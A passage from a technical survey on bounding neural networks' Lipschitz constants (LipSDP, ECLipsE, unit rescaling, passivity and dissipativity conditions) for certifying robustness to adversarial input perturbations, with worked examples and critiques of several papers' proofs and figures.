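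*The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (Kuang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists several exact algorithms based on integer programming and on branch-and-bound, which repeatedly divides the problem into smaller cases. Their running time can grow exponentially with the size of the network, so for larger networks the practical aim is to find a good upper bound in a reasonable time.

### Semidefinite programming

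*Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues, 2019) introduced LipSDP, which searches for such a limit by optimisation. The method assumes slope restriction, which means that the line through any two points on the activation's curve has a slope between two fixed numbers. For ReLU and tanh, these numbers are 0 and 1.

Kuang and colleagues show why the lower bound on the slope of σ matters with a function of the form σ(3x) − σ(2x), where the weights 3 and 2 are just an example. If the slope can be anything between −1 and 1, the gain can be as high as 3 + 2 = 5. If the slope lies between 0 and 1, the two terms can't both change in the same direction as x changes, so the gain is at most 3. If the slope is always 1, the gain is 3 − 2 = 1.

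LipSDP expresses the restriction as a quadratic inequality. Suppose that the input to hidden unit i differs by pᵢ between two runs and its output differs by qᵢ. A slope between 0 and 1 puts qᵢ between 0 and pᵢ, so

qᵢ(pᵢ − qᵢ) ≥ 0.

In the proof for a network with one hidden layer, the input difference is d, the differences entering the hidden units are p = W₁d, and the output difference is W₂q.

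1. Choose a multiplier tᵢ ≥ 0 for each hidden unit. The sum of all tᵢqᵢ(pᵢ − qᵢ) is then at least 0 for any two runs of the network.
2. Look for a number ρ such that ρ‖d‖² − ‖W₂q‖² is at least twice this sum for every d and q, including combinations that the network can't produce.
3. For the combinations that the network does produce, ρ‖d‖² − ‖W₂q‖² is then at least 0, so the gain is at most √ρ.

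Step 2 looks harder than the original problem because it covers more combinations, but it contains only squares and products of the entries of d and q. It holds for all of them exactly when the matrix with the rows

(ρI, −W₁ᵀT) and (−TW₁, 2T − W₂ᵀW₂)

is positive semidefinite, meaning that it has no negative eigenvalue. Here I is the identity matrix, T is the diagonal matrix of multipliers and ᵀ marks a transpose. The unknowns ρ and T enter this matrix linearly, so finding the smallest ρ is a semidefinite program, a type of optimisation problem that standard software can solve to its global minimum.

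For the small network, the best multipliers are 0.5 and 8, with ρ = 2. This can be checked by hand, because the left side of step 2 minus the right side is then a sum of squares:

2(d₁ − ½q₁)² + 2(d₂ − 2q₂)² + (½q₁ − 2q₂)².

This is never negative, so the gain is at most √2, its true value. The multipliers differ by a factor of 16, which compensates for the very different weights into and out of the two hidden units. The product is calculated as if these weights could all reach their worst case together.

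In a deeper network every hidden unit has its own multiplier, and the matrix gains a row and a column of blocks for each layer. LipSDP never gives a worse limit than the product of spectral norms, because it searches over all choices of multipliers, and Syed and Hu (2025) show in *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* that one of these choices reproduces the product exactly.

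The method also works with other slope ranges. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) proves that a narrower range gives a limit at least as tight for the same weights. Leaky ReLU has a narrower range than ReLU, but Fazlyab and colleagues found larger limits for trained leaky ReLU networks than for trained ReLU networks of the same shape. The difference must come from the trained weights.

The main drawback is the cost. Fazlyab and colleagues call the version with one multiplier per hidden unit LipSDP-Neuron. LipSDP-Layer uses a single multiplier for each layer, which makes it faster but less accurate. For the small network it gives 2.612 instead of 1.414. They measured these times for networks with one hidden layer:

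| Hidden units | LipSDP-Neuron | LipSDP-Layer |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5 seconds | 3 seconds |
| 1,000 | 28 seconds | 18 seconds |
| 3,000 | 735 seconds | 473 seconds |

With LipSDP-Neuron, a sixfold increase in units made the computation take about 140 times as long. To handle deep networks, Fazlyab and colleagues split them into sections of five layers, calculated an upper limit on each section's gain and multiplied the limits. LipSDP-Neuron could then process 500 layers of 100 units in about 12 minutes. Multiplying the limits can still overestimate the gain wherever two sections meet, but there are fewer such places than when every layer is treated separately.

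Engineers can also include the matrix inequality in a network's training. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025), for example, changes the variables to make the inequality convex.

### The error in the coupled version

Fazlyab and colleagues proposed a third version, LipSDP-Network, which adds multipliers for pairs of hidden units. They described it as the most accurate of the three, but the limits it gives are not valid.

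The additional multipliers rely on the claim that, for any two hidden units i and j,

(qᵢ − qⱼ)((pᵢ − pⱼ) − (qᵢ − qⱼ)) ≥ 0.

This can fail even though both units use the same activation and any two points on its curve obey the slope restriction. The reason is that qᵢ and qⱼ are differences between two runs, and the two units can be on different parts of the curve. For example, if the input to one ReLU unit rises from 0 to 1 while the input to another rises from −3 to −1, the first output rises by 1 and the second stays at 0. Then pᵢ − pⱼ = −1 and qᵢ − qⱼ = 1, so the expression equals −2. The original proof missed such cases because it used the same starting point for every unit.

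*Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* (2020) showed that LipSDP-Network can return an upper limit arbitrarily close to zero for a network that approximates a cosine, even though the network's true gain is about 1. A certificate based on that limit would wrongly guarantee that no attack could noticeably change the prediction.

LipSDP-Neuron and LipSDP-Layer don't use the false claim, so they remain valid. But the error led Xu and Sivaranjani to exclude Chordal-LipSDP, a faster successor, from their comparisons, because only its setting without coupling gives valid limits. Fazlyab and colleagues observed that the coupled version gave remarkably low limits, but this is no longer evidence that it is accurate.

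### Solving the problem layer by layer

In the LipSDP matrix, each layer shares blocks only with the layers directly before and after it. Xu and Sivaranjani use this structure to break the large matrix inequality into a series of small conditions, one per layer. The network satisfies the large inequality exactly when it satisfies all the small conditions.

Kuang and colleagues explain the result by how each method measures distance. The product uses the ordinary length of the difference after every layer and discards its direction. The layer-by-layer method uses a weighted squared length, dₖᵀMₖdₖ, in which the matrix Mₖ gives some directions more weight than others. It chooses these matrices so that the weighted length never grows from one layer to the next. It converts back to ordinary length only at the output, so it never multiplies the norms of the hidden layers together.

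For activations with slopes between 0 and 1, the calculation starts with M₀ = I and continues with

Mₖ = Λₖ − ¼ΛₖWₖMₖ₋₁⁻¹WₖᵀΛₖ,

where Λₖ now holds the multipliers of layer k. If K is the last layer, the limit on the gain is the square root of ‖W_K M_{K−1}⁻¹ W_Kᵀ‖. What remains is to choose the multipliers. Xu and Sivaranjani offer two ways:

- ECLipsE solves a small semidefinite program for each layer, taking the weights of the next layer into account.
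- ECLipsE-Fast uses a single multiplier per layer and calculates it from a formula, without looking at the next layer.

Both choose the multipliers in order and never revise them, so they can miss the best combination for the whole network. In practice ECLipsE loses very little by this. In Xu and Sivaranjani's tests on random networks, its limits were at most about 1% above those of LipSDP-Neuron wherever the latter finished in time. These are the results for a network with 20 layers of 80 units, on a laptop:

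| Method | Limit on the gain | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Product of spectral norms | 4.023 | not measured |
| ECLipsE-Fast | 3.544 | 0.05 seconds |
| LipSDP-Layer | 3.531 | 125 seconds |
| ECLipsE | 3.078 | 28 seconds |
| LipSDP-Neuron | 3.077 | 303 seconds |

The advantage grows with depth. Xu and Sivaranjani estimate that doubling the number of layers multiplies the computation by 16 for LipSDP but only by 2 for their own methods. With 100 layers of 80 units, neither version of LipSDP finished within 15 minutes, while ECLipsE took 157 seconds and ECLipsE-Fast 0.14 seconds. ECLipsE scales less well with width, because its computation grows with the fourth power of the number of units per layer. With 50 layers, it exceeded a 30-minute limit once the layers had 300 units. ECLipsE-Fast handled layers of 1,000 units in under 16 seconds.

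Xu and Sivaranjani also report that the averaged bound, computed with a program called CPLip, was the most accurate method on small networks, but the numbers they print can't be right. For one two-layer network, they give a product of 1.020 and an averaged bound of 0.469. The two-layer formula never gives less than half the product, which is 0.510 here. The printed CPLip values are probably too small by a factor of two, and doubling them makes them almost identical to those of LipSDP-Layer.

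Syed and Hu improved on ECLipsE-Fast without using semidefinite programs. They noticed that scaling the multiplier in its formula by a constant other than 1 also gives a valid limit, and that 1 is often not the best choice. For the small network, ECLipsE-Fast gives a limit of 3.043, but a constant of 1.6 lowers this to 2.613. They also derived formulas that give every hidden unit its own multiplier. One of these uses sums over the rows of a matrix instead of calculating a spectral norm at each step.

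Syed and Hu generated their deep test networks with Xu and Sivaranjani's code, and ECLipsE-Fast gives the same limits in both sets of results, so we can compare them directly. All these networks have 100 units per layer:

| Layers | Product | ECLipsE-Fast | Row sums | ECLipsE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.346 | 0.310 | 0.30 | 0.276 |
| 50 | 46.5 | 39.5 | 37.4 | 33.3 |
| 100 | 95.3 | 74.6 | 67.6 | 57.7 |

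With 100 layers, the row sums close about 40% of the gap between ECLipsE-Fast and ECLipsE. On smaller networks trained to recognise handwritten digits, the row sums often did worse than ECLipsE-Fast, and another of Syed and Hu's formulas lowered the limits by 3% to 8%. Each formula gives a valid limit, so Syed and Hu recommend computing all the limits and keeping the smallest.

In *Lipschitz constant estimation for general neural network architectures using control tools*, Pauli, Gramlich and Allgöwer (2024) extend the layer-by-layer approach beyond fully connected networks. They treat the layers as successive moments in time and derive a similar recursion for convolutional and pooling layers, which are common in image models. Without such a method, one has to write each convolution as an ordinary weight matrix, which can be enormous.

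### Rescaling the hidden units

Kuang and colleagues found a much simpler way to get part of the same benefit. If one halves all the weights and the bias going into a ReLU unit and doubles the weights coming out of it, the network computes the same function, but the spectral norms and their product change. Rescaling units badly enough can make the product arbitrarily large without changing any prediction.

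The same freedom can reduce the product. In the small network, we can halve the weights into the first hidden unit and double its output weight, then double the weights into the second unit and halve its output weight. The hidden weights become diag(1, 1) and the output weights become (1, 1), so the product falls to 1 × 1.414, which is the network's true gain.

For larger networks, Kuang and colleagues let an optimiser search for the best scales. On a digit-recognition network with two hidden layers of 100 units, the results were:

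| Method | Limit on the gain | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Product of spectral norms | 26.78 | not given |
| Product after rescaling | 21.94 | 31 seconds |
| ECLipsE | 17.88 | 4 minutes 46 seconds |

Rescaling achieved 54% of the reduction in about a ninth of the time. Kuang and colleagues report that the remaining gap almost disappears in some other cases, such as networks trained with an adaptive optimiser, which adjusts the step size for each weight. The rescaled product is also a valid limit for activations such as tanh, although rescaling the units of a tanh network would change its predictions. The proof works because the scales cancel when inserted into the formula for the network's slope.

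The choice of method makes a large difference to the certificate even for the small network. The last column shows the limit on the rise in squared loss for a residual of 0.5 and a budget of 0.1:

| Method | Limit on the gain | Slack of the gain limit | Limit on the loss rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of spectral norms | 4.123 | 2.92 | 0.582 |
| ECLipsE-Fast | 3.043 | 2.15 | 0.397 |
| Averaged bound | 2.769 | 1.96 | 0.354 |
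| LipSDP-Layer | 2.612 | 1.85 | 0.329 |
| LipSDP-Neuron, rescaled product or on/off supremum | 1.414 | 1 | 0.161 |

### Patterns that no input can produce

The small network is unusually favourable, because some input switches on both hidden units at once. In other networks the worst on/off pattern may never occur. Consider

f(x) = max(0, x) − max(0, −x),

which is just a complicated way of writing f(x) = x. Its true gain is 1. The hidden weights are 1 and −1 and so are the output weights, which gives a product of √2·√2 = 2. The linear network, the on/off supremum, the averaged bound and LipSDP-Neuron also give 2, because they allow for both units being on together. No input does this, since x and −x can't both be positive.

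This example also shows that the gain of the linear network is not a lower limit on the true gain. Fazlyab and colleagues treated it as one when judging how close their upper limits were to the true gain of digit-recognition networks. Their limits were tighter than those of the other methods they tested, but being close to the linear network's gain does not show that they were nearly exact.

The biases help determine which on/off patterns can occur, but none of the methods in this section uses them. Kuang and colleagues construct a network with one input and, for instance, 100 hidden ReLU units, all with an input weight of 1. Half of the output weights are 1 and the other half are −1. If all the biases are equal, the units cancel and the prediction never changes, so the true gain is 0. If the units with positive output weights have a bias of −1 and the others have a bias of 1, only the second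 group is on when x is between −1 and 1, and the gain is 50. The weights are the same in both cases, so the bounds are too. The product is 100, while the averaged bound, the on/off supremum and LipSDP all give 50, which is exact for the unequal biases but infinitely loose when the biases are equal.

It is hard to tell how much of a trained network's limit comes from patterns that never occur. Bose (2022), in *Lipschitz Bound Analysis of Neural Networks*, calculated a product of 997.5 for a digit-recognition network and a tighter limit of 406.7, but the largest ratio among the pairs of test images was 27.9. The true gain could be anywhere between 27.9 and 406.7, because the test images may not include the worst pair. Kuang and colleagues mention a method from October 2026 by Biertümpfel, Hu and Seiler that combines semidefinite programming with an exponential-time search to reduce some of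 this looseness.

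## Lyapunov and passivity conditions on each layer

Control engineers often have to prove that a machine will settle down after a disturbance, which they do by tracking energy. If a system can't release more energy than it receives, a small disturbance can't grow without limit. Several researchers have applied this idea to neural networks, hoping to find a condition that an engineer could enforce on each layer separately so that the layers together would limit the effect of an attack.

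### Storage, supply and passivity

Aleksandr Lyapunov proved a system stable by finding an energy-like function that keeps falling until the system comes to rest. Dissipativity extends this idea to systems with inputs and outputs. *Learning Neural Controllers with Optimality and Stability Guarantees Using Input-Output Dissipativity* (Wang, Miao and colleagues, 2025) defines it with a storage function, which measures the energy held in the system's internal state, and a supply rate, which measures how fast energy flows in. A system is dissipative if its stored energy never rises faster than the supply rate.

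In an electrical circuit, for example, the supply rate is voltage times current. Engineers call a circuit of resistors and capacitors passive because it can store energy or turn it into heat but can't generate any.

An ordinary layer of a trained network has no memory and so can't store anything. For such a layer, dissipativity just means that the supply rate is never negative. To study attacks, we apply the condition to the difference between two runs. Suppose that the inputs to a layer differ by d and its outputs by q. The layer is incrementally passive if d·q ≥ 0 for every pair of inputs, which means that the output never moves against the input. A more general condition uses two numbers, the passivity indices δ and ν:

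d·q ≥ δ‖q‖² + ν‖d‖².

A positive δ gives a finite gain. If ν is zero or positive, then δ‖q‖² ≤ d·q ≤ ‖d‖·‖q‖, and dividing by ‖q‖ gives ‖q‖ ≤ ‖d‖/δ. The gain is therefore at most 1/δ. If ν is negative, the gain can be larger than 1/δ, but completing the square still gives a finite limit:

‖q − d/(2δ)‖ ≤ r‖d‖, where r = √(1 − 4δν)/(2δ).

For a layer with one input and one output, this inequality confines the point (d, q) to a cone between two lines through the origin with slopes a = 1/(2δ) − r and b = 1/(2δ) + r, where r = √(1 − 4δν)/(2δ). Solving for δ and ν gives δ = 1/(a + b) and ν = ab/(a + b). The product δν can't exceed ¼, because r would then not be real and no layer could satisfy the condition.

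| Layer | Slopes a and b | δ | ν | Limit on the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0 and 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Leaky ReLU with constant 0.1 | 0.1 and 1 | 0.909 | 0.091 | 1 |
| Half of ReLU | 0 and 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| A layer that can reverse changes | −0.5 and 2 | 0.667 | −0.667 | 2 |

### How one layer can compensate for another

The layer that can reverse changes isn't passive, but a network that contains it can still have a positive δ. Let the input difference d become q₁ after one layer and q₂ after the next. Adding the inequalities for the two layers gives

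q₁·(d + q₂) − s‖q₁‖² ≥ δ₂‖q₂‖² + ν₁‖d‖², where s = δ₁ + ν₂.

Only the sum s matters for the hidden difference q₁, so a large δ in one layer can make up for a negative ν in the next. If s is positive, the left side is at most ‖d + q₂‖²/(4s), whatever q₁ is. Rearranging then gives the indices of the two layers together:

δ = 2sδ₂ − ½ and ν = 2sν₁ − ½.

If the halved ReLU comes first and the layer that can reverse changes comes second, then s = 1.333. The pair therefore has δ = 1.278 and ν = −0.5, so its gain is at most 1.13. This bound is valid, but multiplying the two layers' gains gives a slightly tighter one, 0.5 × 2 = 1, and is easier to calculate.

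### Why a positive ν is unavailable in regression

A positive ν is possible only if different inputs always produce different outputs. If two different inputs produce the same output, then q = 0 and the inequality becomes 0 ≥ ν‖d‖², which is false for any positive ν. ReLU fails this condition because it turns all negative numbers into zero. Every layer with fewer outputs than inputs also fails, because its weight matrix maps some nonzero input change to zero. So does a regression network with several inputs and one output, because some different inputs always produce the same prediction.

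Regression networks can still have a negative ν. The product d·q requires the same number of inputs and outputs, but we can pad the shorter vector with zeros. For the small network with two inputs, δ = 1 then requires ν = −1.207 or lower. This limits the gain to 1.707, while its true value is 1.414. Raising δ to 10 requires ν = −19.01 and lowers the limit to 1.430. As δ grows, the cone becomes more symmetric around zero, and the passivity condition approaches an ordinary limit on the gain.

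### A cascade theorem for a very restricted attacker

In *Connecting Lyapunov Control Theory to Adversarial Attacks*, Rahnama, Nguyen and Raff (2019) applied passivity to the case of a deliberately weak attacker, who can only add the same number to every input. They say this case has little practical importance and use it to demonstrate the method.

Their theorem covers networks with N > 2 layers in which every layer satisfies d·q ≥ νₗ‖d‖² for some positive νₗ. Let q₁, …, q_N be the differences after each layer and d the difference in the network's input. For every constant ρ above

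cos(π/(N + 1))^(N+1) / (ν₁ · … · ν_N),

the theorem states that some positive constant η satisfies

0 ≤ −η(‖q₁‖² + … + ‖q_N‖²) + ρ‖q_N‖² + d·q_N.

(They write ε for η, but ε is the attack budget here.) To turn this into a limit on the output, they drop the hidden layers and use the fact that d·q_N ≤ (β/2)‖d‖² + ‖q_N‖²/(2β) for any positive β. The result is

(η − ρ − 1/(2β))·‖q_N‖² ≤ (β/2)·‖d‖².

This limits the output change only if η − ρ − 1/(2β) is positive, so η has to be larger than ρ. The theorem doesn't ensure this, because it guarantees only that η is positive. Rahnama and colleagues say one can choose η and β almost arbitrarily as long as the expression stays positive, but η depends on the network, so it can't be chosen freely.

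The formula fails for a network of three layers that each multiply their input by K. For any K of at least 1, each layer satisfies the condition with νₗ = 1, so ρ only has to exceed 0.25. With ρ = 0.26, η = 2 and β = 1, the formula gives an upper limit of 0.40 on the squared gain, but the actual squared gain is 1 for K = 1 and a million for K = 10. This happens because the condition only sets a lower limit on how far each layer moves its output, which can't provide an upper limit on the network's gain.

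The training method has the same problem. For a leaky ReLU layer with n inputs and negative slope a, the method penalises the network if the sum of the layer's weights falls below nνₗ/a. Doubling all the weights makes this requirement easier to meet, but it also raises the gain.

The proof of this weight rule also assumes that every layer receives a constant shift, which is usually true only of the first layer. If the first layer has weights diag(1, 4), the second has weights diag(10, −5), and all units are in their positive range, a shift of (0.1, 0.1) becomes (0.1, 0.4) after the first layer and (1, −2) after the second. The second layer then has d·q = −0.7, so it isn't passive for this change. Both layers still satisfy the weight rule for νₗ = 1 and a = 0.5, since each layer's weights add up to 5 and the rule requires more than 4.

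Rahnama and colleagues tested the method on six regression tasks, including predicting house prices, murders, the location of CT slices and the risk posed by software files. They reduced each data set to 10 inputs, scaled the targets to between 0 and 1, and trained networks with 2, 6 or 12 hidden layers. With an attack budget of 0.5, the rise in loss never exceeded the calculated bound. It was often far below the bound, though the gap was much smaller for the network with six hidden layers trained on ship turbine data. They suggest the gap arises because the bound covers all possible inputs, while real data occupy only a small part of the input space. But they don't report which η and β they used, and the theorem doesn't determine a suitable η, so the absence of violations doesn't confirm the bound.

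### From a norm limit to passivity, and back

Rahnama, Nguyen and Raff (2019), in *Robust Design of Deep Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks*, extended the approach to all ℓ2 attacks. The paper appeared at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2020 and uses both indices. Its Theorem 3 states that a layer with δ > 0 and δν ≤ ¼ has these indices if its spectral norm satisfies

‖W‖ ≤ 1/δ² + 2|ν|/δ.

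An engineer could then choose δ and ν for each layer and enforce them by limiting its spectral norm during training.

The layer y = −0.5u is a counterexample. With δ = 1 and ν = 0.2, the theorem allows a norm of up to 1.4, and this layer has a norm of 0.5. But for an input change of 1, d·q = −0.5, while passivity requires at least 0.25 + 0.2 = 0.45. The proof in Appendix B doesn't exclude this layer because it assumes a leaky ReLU with slopes between 0 and 1 but places no condition on the signs of the weights.

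The error lies in the direction of the proof, which runs as follows:

1. Assume that the layer satisfies d·q ≥ δ‖q‖² + ν‖d‖².
2. Use d·q ≤ ‖d‖²/(2δ) + (δ/2)‖q‖² to replace the product.
3. Conclude that ‖q‖² ≤ (1/δ² + 2|ν|/δ)·‖d‖².

This proves that a passive layer has a limited gain, but the theorem needs the converse, that a layer with a limited norm is passive. The theorem also limits the norm, whereas the proof limits its square. No upper limit on the norm can ensure a positive ν, because a layer with all-zero weights satisfies every such limit, yet its output never changes.

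Rahnama and colleagues then combine the layers in Theorem 4 by building a matrix from the layers' indices and the desired indices of the whole network. They require this matrix to be quasi-dominant, meaning that there is a positive number pᵢ for each row i such that the row's diagonal entry times pᵢ is at least the sum of the absolute values of its other entries, each multiplied by the pⱼ for its column j.

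The worked example in Appendix F doesn't meet this requirement. The top row of its matrix is (0.03, −0.5, 0, 0.5) and the bottom row is (0.5, 0, −0.5, 0.08). The top row requires p₁ to be at least 16.7 times p₄, while the bottom row requires p₄ to be at least 6.25 times p₁. These conditions can't both hold. The matrix also isn't positive definite, contrary to the paper's claim, because 0.03 × 0.08 is less than 0.5².

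Other choices of indices don't help if the network's own δ and ν are to be zero or positive. If the matrix for n layers were quasi-dominant, the sum of

νₗvₗ² + δₗvₗ₊₁² − vₗvₗ₊₁

over all layers, minus νv₁² + δvₙ₊₁² + v₁vₙ₊₁, could never be negative for any numbers v₁, …, vₙ₊₁. Set v₁ = 1 and make each later number equal to the previous one divided by 2δₗ. Each layer then contributes (νₗ − 1/(4δₗ))vₗ², which is never positive because δₗνₗ ≤ ¼. The subtracted part is positive, so the total is negative. No network with positive δₗ in every layer can satisfy the conditions of Theorem 4.

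### Depth, end layers and residual blocks

Corollary 2 gives the resulting bound for the whole network:

‖output change‖² ≤ (1/δ² + 2ν/δ)·ε².

This bound is correct if the network has the indices δ and ν. It doesn't include the number of layers, and Rahnama and colleagues conclude that the success of an attack doesn't depend on depth. But δ and ν describe the whole network, and limits on the norms of its layers don't determine them. In one of their designs, each of the three layers has a norm limit of 1.83. A chain of ReLU units, each with weight 1.83, has a gain of 6.13 with three layers and about 421 with ten.

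They also conclude that the first and last layers affect robustness most, because the network's ν must be below ν₁ and its δ below the δ of the last layer. This conclusion depends on Theorem 4, whose conditions can't be met. If we instead bound the gain by the product of the layers' spectral norms, halving any layer's norm halves the bound.

A residual block adds its input to the output of its inner layers, so y = u + F(u). Rahnama and colleagues argue that this makes the block less robust, and they require it to satisfy δ < ½ and δ + ν > 1. These conditions put both edges of the cone above 1. For one of their choices, δ = 0.351 and ν = 0.711, the edges are 1.36 and 1.48. A block with these indices must amplify every change by at least 36%, whereas a defence should dampen changes.

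Adding the input u to F(u) makes passivity easier to achieve, although it can raise the gain to at most 1 plus the gain of F. *LipKernel* (Pauli, Wang and colleagues, 2024) notes that μu + F(u) is incrementally passive whenever the gain of F is below μ.

### Recomputing the printed bounds

To test Corollary 2, Rahnama and colleagues attacked three-layer networks trained to recognise handwritten digits. They used projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that takes many small steps and stays within the budget, and they recorded the average change in the output. The next table gives their results for δ = 0.89 and ν = 0.28, with the value of Corollary 2 and the limit from the product of the three norm limits added for comparison:

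| Budget | Measured average change | Corollary 2 | Bound printed in the paper | Product of norm limits × budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.244 | 0.138 | 0.435 | 0.613 |
| 0.2 | 0.490 | 0.275 | 0.615 | 1.226 |
| 0.3 | 0.736 | 0.413 | 0.753 | 1.839 |

The measured changes are almost 80% larger than Corollary 2 allows, and since they are averages, some individual changes must be at least as large. Corollary 2 and the paper's introduction both give the bound as √c·ε, where c = 1/δ² + 2ν/δ = 1.89. The printed bounds instead equal √(cε), which is larger when the budget ε is below 1.

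A different definition of the budget doesn't explain this. The measured changes triple when ε triples. If the paper's ε were the squared size of the attack, the printed formula would be correct, but the changes should then grow with the square root of ε. The appendices give the pixel range as −0.5 to 0.5 and describe no other scaling.

Rahnama and colleagues report that the measured changes come closer to the bound as the attack budget grows, and describe their bounds as empirically tight. The gap narrows because the measured changes grow linearly with the budget, while the bound grows with its square root. If the measured changes continued to grow at the same rate, they would exceed the printed bound at a budget of about 0.31, just above the largest budget in the table.

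The indices can't be right for this network. With δ = 0.89 and ν = 0.28, the gain would be at most 0.59, but the measurements show a gain of at least 2.45. The network takes 784-pixel images and its layers have 50, 20 and 10 units, so every layer has fewer outputs than inputs. This means none can have the positive ν that the design assigns to it.

In the experiment, training with norm limits made the outputs less sensitive. At an attack budget of 0.1, they changed by 0.244 on average, compared with 1.233 for a network trained without the limits.

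### What the norm limits still provide

Even without a passivity theorem, limiting the spectral norm of each layer limits the product of these norms and therefore the gain of the network. For the three-layer network, the product is at most 1.83³ = 6.13 if the trained weights stay within their limits. The measured changes are well below the values in the last column of the table. For a regression network with this gain, a residual of 0.5 and a budget of 0.1, the certified rise in squared loss would be at most 0.99.

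Rahnama and colleagues also argue that choosing a separate limit for each layer works better than using the same limit everywhere. They compared both approaches on AlexNet, an image classifier with five layers in their version, using the CIFAR-10 image set and PGD attacks:

| Norm limits | Product of the limits | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, ε = 0.1 | Accuracy, ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 in every layer | 1 | 44% | 43.7% | 41.9% |
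| 1.6 in every layer | 10.5 | 68% | 66.5% | 52.2% |
| 2.0 in every layer | 32 | 74% | 71.7% | 50.0% |
| Different limits (three designs) | About 22 | 74% | 72.0–72.2% | 52.0–52.3% |

With separate limits for each layer, the network was as accurate on clean data as with the loosest uniform limit, and as accurate under strong attack as with a tighter one. The separate limits improved accuracy by at most about two percentage points over a uniform limit of 2.0, and their product was also smaller. A fairer comparison would use a uniform limit of about 1.86, which gives the same product, but the experiments didn't include one.

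The benefits were larger when compared with no limits. In a separate test at a budget of 0.4, the norm limits raised the accuracy of AlexNet from 36.7% to as much as 51.0%. On ImageNet, a much larger image set, the gain was 2 to 4 points against a single-step attack of the same size. All these tests measure whether a classifier picks the right category, so they provide little evidence of how much a regression loss would rise.

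### A valid certificate for each layer

Aquino, Rahnama and colleagues (2022) say in *Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks in Neural Networks Using Incremental Dissipativity* that the CVPR paper offered a passivity approach but no certificate. They provide one as a matrix inequality for each layer.

Let m be the average and p the product of the smallest and largest slopes of the activation. The layer has the indices δ and ν if a diagonal matrix T with no negative entries makes the matrix with the rows

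(T − δI, ½I − mTW) and (½I − mWᵀT, pWᵀTW − νI)

positive semidefinite. The entries of T are multipliers with the same role as in LipSDP. This condition runs in the right direction, because it starts from the weights and proves passivity. For the layer y = −0.5u with δ = 1 and ν = 0.2, the determinant is −0.95t − 0.05, where t is the multiplier. This is negative for every permitted t, so the test correctly rejects the layer.

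Aquino and colleagues combine the layers with a matrix like the one in Theorem 4, but require it to be semidefinite instead of quasi-dominant, a condition that some networks can satisfy. (The published matrix has the wrong sign in front of each hidden layer's δ. The sum δ₁ + ν₂ in the two-layer calculation above has the correct sign.) They also allow ν to be negative, and warn that requiring it to be positive may be too restrictive.

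Solving the matrix inequality repeatedly during training is slow, so the paper derives a limit on the spectral norm of the weight matrix W that is enough to satisfy it. But W and −W have the same norm, so a norm limit can only guarantee a cone that contains slopes of both signs. The experiments use δ = 0.4 and ν = −2 for the whole network. By the paper's formula, these indices allow slopes from −1.31 to 3.81, although the paper gives the range as −0.215 to 0.465.

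If a single leaky ReLU layer with fewer outputs than inputs had to meet these indices by itself, the rule would limit its norm to 1.14, because a larger norm might let the slope fall below the lower edge of the cone. That norm limit alone keeps the layer's gain at or below 1.14, a much tighter bound than the 3.81 that the cone provides. Using passivity therefore gives a worse result if the aim is only to limit the loss rise. The cone can still be useful to a control engineer who needs to know the direction of the response as well as its size.

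Aquino and colleagues tested the norm limits on digit recognition and CIFAR-10 with attack budgets of 0.1 to 0.5. Networks with these limits kept more of their accuracy than networks trained normally or with a penalty on squared weights, especially under stronger attacks.

### Dissipativity without passivity

More recent work keeps the idea of a supply rate but drops the product d·q. In *LipKernel*, each layer satisfies a condition of the form

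qᵀXₖq ≤ dᵀXₖ₋₁d,

where the matrices Xₖ₋₁ and Xₖ define weighted lengths like those in ECLipsE. The limit on one layer's output serves as the limit on the next layer's input. Setting the first matrix to L²I and the last to I gives a gain of at most L for the whole network. Inputs and outputs no longer need the same number of entries, and a layer may reverse a change without penalty. ECLipsE analyses a finished network, but Pauli and colleagues construct the weights so that the condition holds throughout training.

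*LipSSM* (Yoshino, Uchida et al., 2026) extends this to layers with memory, which process a sequence one step at a time. The storage function matters again here because an input change can stay in a layer's state and affect later outputs. If the internal states of two runs differ by z, the stored energy is zᵀPz for some positive definite matrix P. At every step, the increase in stored energy plus the weighted squared output difference can't exceed the weighted squared input difference. Both runs start from the same state, so the stored energy starts at zero, and summing over all steps shows that the total weighted squared output difference can't exceed the total weighted squared input difference.

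The limit was checked by searching for the inputs and weights that produced the largest gain. With a limit of 1, the search found gains between 0.996 and 1.000 in networks of one to eight layers. The construction can therefore nearly reach its limit, but a trained network may stay far below it.

A test on a prediction task shows how far. Yoshino and colleagues trained networks to imitate a system that adds each new input to a fraction α of its previous state and passes the result through tanh. The limit on the gain was 10 in every case:

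| α | Largest gain found, LipSSM | Normalised squared error, LipSSM | Normalised squared error, LipKernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.0005 | 0.13–0.31 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 0.0006 | 0.18–0.37 |
| 0.9 | 6.0 | 0.0031 | 0.43–0.70 |

For α = 0.1, the certified limit was about nine times the largest gain found. The target system has a gain of only about 1.1 in that case, so the certificate was loose mainly because the limit was set higher than the task required. LipSSM was far more accurate than LipKernel, which uses only the last few inputs. That limited memory can't fully explain the difference, because at α = 0.1 inputs from more than a few steps back hardly matter. However, LipSSM took about 100 minutes to train, compared with 10 for LipKernel, and its predictions were around 8 to 14 times slower.

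Energy methods are also useful when a network's output affects its own later inputs, as in a controller that steers a vehicle. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) gives two conditions that limit the gain of such a loop. One uses dissipativity, and the other needs only an upper limit on the network's gain, which an engineer can calculate beforehand with a method for ordinary networks. The size of the remaining matrix inequality then depends on the controlled system and the width of the network's last layer, but not on the network's depth.

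## Residual and recurrent networks as systems that evolve in steps

In a deep residual network, each block adds its input to the output of its inner layers, so the numbers inside the network change a little from one block to the next. A recurrent network also updates its internal numbers in steps, one for each item in a sequence. We can treat these numbers as the state of a system and ask whether two nearby states drift apart. Mathematicians have long studied this question for differential equations, and some of their results also apply to networks.

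### A residual layer as an Euler step

A differential equation x′ = g(x) specifies how fast a state x changes. Euler's method solves it approximately, by assuming that the rate stays constant for a short time h and then recalculating it:

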